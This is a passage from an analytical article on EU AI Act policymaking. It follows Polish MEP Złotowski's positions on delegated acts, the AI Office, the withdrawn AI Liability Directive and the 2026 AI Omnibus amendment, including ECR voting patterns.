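3. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
4. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, home insurance joins the list.

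This procedure favours the Commission. Abstentions and absences by MEPs have the same effect as votes against an objection, and neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. Their stronger option is to revoke the Commission's power altogether, which either can do at any time. Otherwise the power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

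The Commission can also use delegated acts to loosen the law. The exceptions in Article 6 are narrower than the one Złotowski proposed in 2022, but the Commission can widen them if it has solid evidence that a type of system is harmless and the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot exempt systems that profile people, so the company with the recruitment program would not benefit.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

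The AI Act divides supervision between the Commission and the member states. The AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and test the models, and it helps draw up codes of practice. The Act allowed the Commission to fine these providers from August 2026.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out third-party conformity assessments. Member states also sit on the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and tries to ensure the law is applied consistently.

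If the small Polish company built its recruitment program on a large American model, the Polish authority would supervise the company and the AI Office would supervise the model's maker. If the maker also sold its own recruitment program based on that model, the AI Office would have powers over that program too.

Several speakers in the March 2024 debate expected a lot from the office, according to the European Parliament's record. Breton said that recruitment had begun and that work on guidelines and codes of practice would start as soon as the Act was adopted. Benifei wanted to help companies comply voluntarily before the rules became binding. Voss, the most demanding, said that the text was unclear in places, that the office should urgently resolve this, and that it needed the right people. He also warned that the EU should not become the world's parking-ticket authority.

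Voss and Złotowski had similar worries about innovation, and both thought much depended on how competent the enforcers were. But Voss looked to a European office for a uniform interpretation, while Złotowski named the member states first.

Złotowski's later speeches suggest that he chose this order deliberately. He objected to central powers in several plenary speeches collected on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts. In October 2024 he accused the Commission of using new laws to expand its competences at the expense of the member states. In July 2025 he wanted it to have only a coordinating role in emergency stockpiles, and in November 2025 he opposed an EU-wide ban on social media for children because he thought such decisions should be made as close as possible to citizens. These remarks were not about the AI Office, but they make it unlikely that he would welcome a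 larger one.

### His speeches after the vote

Złotowski's tone became harsher within months of the vote. On 23 October 2024, in a debate on EU bureaucracy, he said that overregulation had become a threat to development and innovation. He ended with a list of remedies, the last being to stop deterring investment in artificial intelligence. He did not name the AI Act, although it was the EU's main law on AI and had entered into force in August.

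He mentioned the Act by name on 16 December, in a debate on the cost of innovation. He said that the EU had only recently adopted "extremely ambitious legislation in the form of the AI Act" and was already planning another law, the AI Liability Directive. He argued that such rules were starting to duplicate and exclude one another and to form a labyrinth that small and medium-sized firms could not get through. He said that if this continued, Europe would be "technologically colonised" and reduced to consuming other countries' products.

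In March he had presented lighter burdens for small firms as one of the Act's achievements. The two positions are compatible, since a law can spare small firms some work and still add to the total. In December he mainly criticized the accumulation of laws. He spoke of the AI Act as something "we adopted" and did not call for its repeal or say he regretted his vote.

He made these two speeches before any of the Act's main duties applied. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. He was therefore criticising the burden he expected, before member states had begun enforcing the Act.

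On 7 May 2025 he said he feared that the Commission's promises of deregulation would remain an empty slogan. He added that the best proof of its sincerity would be to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which he had already been working against for months.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The AI Act sets obligations for companies but mostly leaves compensation to other laws. A victim usually has to prove that a fault caused the damage, which can be very difficult when a complex AI system produced the decision. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it.

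This time Złotowski was drafting a committee's position himself, as IMCO's rapporteur for its opinion on the proposal. His *Oświadczenie o świadomości konfliktów interesów* (2024), the conflict-of-interest declaration that rapporteurs must submit, is dated 24 September 2024. The lead committee was legal affairs (JURI), where Voss was rapporteur and Złotowski became the ECR's shadow rapporteur in November.

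The European Parliament's data list six meetings he held on the directive as rapporteur. Five were with companies or business groups, including Cisco, Qualcomm and the software association BSA, and one was with the European Consumer Organisation. The data don't include what anyone said.

He flatly rejected the proposed directive on AI liability when he presented his view to IMCO on 28 January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. He said that new legislation would harm business, and that the EU should first look at the full impact of the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. Hahn agreed, calling the proposal "profoundly unnecessary", and said she knew of no case that existing law would not cover.

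Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive. Voss also defended it, arguing that one set of rules could be simpler for companies than 27 different national liability laws. He was willing to drop it if it brought no added value.

The recruitment program is a difficult example for the opponents. If it discriminated against a woman who had taken a career break, the Product Liability Directive would not help her, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss but not discrimination as such. Hahn was right that she could already sue under anti-discrimination law, but the proposed directive would have made it easier for her to get the evidence.

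Złotowski wanted to wait for the effects of the product liability rules, which was reasonable but would take a long time. Those rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody has yet been able to study how well they work for AI.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Złotowski welcomed this in committee a week later, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. But the same day, IMCO chose to continue its work, Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. This left Złotowski drafting an opinion on a proposal that he and the Commission both wanted withdrawn. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* called the situation "singular".

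He won the vote in committee. On 20 May IMCO adopted the opinion by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous*. The opinion rejected the proposal outright. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* summarises its reasons:

- The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already impose stricter duties on developers and users.
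- The Commission had no market data and relied on hypothetical cases.
- Some definitions and procedural questions remained open.
- The directive could deter innovation, burden national courts and encourage predatory lawsuits.

In its first reason, the opinion uses the AI Act as an argument against more regulation, although five months earlier Złotowski had described the Act as part of the labyrinth.

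The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* called the majority overwhelming.

Złotowski got the result he wanted, but his opinion did not cause it, since the Commission had announced the withdrawal three months before the committee voted. Kroet attributes the withdrawal to a lack of progress in negotiations. Złotowski's opposition in January may have helped persuade the Commission that agreement was unlikely. Poland's government took the opposite position. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Polish presidency of the Council had wanted to continue work on the proposal.

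### Late authorities and missing standards

Many member states initially fell short of the commitment Złotowski had asked for, missing the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Poland was one of them. Its AI bill was still in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, in May 2026, and the president did not sign the law that creates the Polish sandbox until July. Law and Justice had been in opposition since December 2023, so a government of its opponents was responsible for preparing the bill.

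The other problem was that technical standards were not ready in time. The Act requires, for example, that high-risk systems be accurate and secure, but it leaves much of the detail to harmonised European standards, which come mainly from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows these standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without them, it has to work out for itself what is good enough, which is hardest for small firms.

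Złotowski's condition was therefore sound but incomplete. National delays held up the Act, but even a punctual and competent authority would have had no finished standards to work with. Breton had called standards a key element for high-risk systems in the March debate.

### The amendment of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in setting up the authorities and the lack of standards. The main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied to recruitment programs and other listed uses from 2 August 2026.

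The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was only six days before the old deadline. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

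In December 2026 the Act's most demanding duties are still a year away, and it is too early to say how well member states will enforce them.

Some of the other changes address complaints like Złotowski's. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules through secondary legislation, and it must publish guidance to help companies covered by other product laws avoid unnecessary costs. This removes one of the overlaps in the labyrinth he described, but gives the Commission another rule-making power.

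The amendment also bans AI tools that create nude images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also expands the AI Office's role in enforcement. The Commission had proposed putting the office in sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, success would depend less on the member states than it did when Złotowski spoke.

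### How the ECR spoke and voted on it

Piotr Müller, another Polish MEP from Law and Justice, followed the amendment for the ECR in IMCO, and the Belgian MEP Assita Kanko did so in LIBE. Złotowski had a smaller role. Parliament's data list him from 20 December 2025 as shadow rapporteur for the opinion of a committee advising the two lead committees.

The ECR first supported the amendment, voting for Parliament's position in the joint committee. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates that vote to 18 March 2026. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Müller called the vote "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted realistic deadlines, fewer unworkable duties and more room for research and business.

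Müller also regretted that the committees had rejected an ECR amendment requiring the Commission to keep clear records of its contacts with major AI providers. He argued that proper scrutiny was essential because the Commission was gaining significant powers under the Act. Müller went further than Złotowski's 2024 remark by backing a specific check on the Commission.

The full Parliament then adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The ECR had about 80 members, so many of them must have voted in favour.

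After the negotiations with the Council, the ECR group withdrew its support. It tabled amendments to the agreed text, but Agence Europe reports that Parliament did not vote on them because a majority backed the compromise. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 13 ECR members voted in favour, none voted against and 62 abstained in the final vote on 16 June 2026. This means 17% of the group's voting members supported a law to lighten and delay the Act, compared with 64% who had supported the Act itself in March 2024.

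The group's reason was that the changes did not go far enough. In an ECR Group statement, Müller said the law still put too much emphasis on compliance and control, and that the Commission was "drawing further competences away from the Member States". Kanko was more positive, and thought the longer deadlines were better than nothing, especially with the ban on nude images.

Abstaining carried little risk, because most of the EPP, the Social Democrats, Renew and the Greens voted in favour and the deal passed easily. Had Parliament rejected it, companies would have faced the original deadline less than seven weeks later, the opposite of what the ECR wanted.

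Złotowski most likely abstained, as did more than four in five of the ECR members who voted, and the objections Müller raised were close to his own. The group totals do not show individual votes, but no ECR member voted against, so he either abstained, voted in favour or missed the vote.
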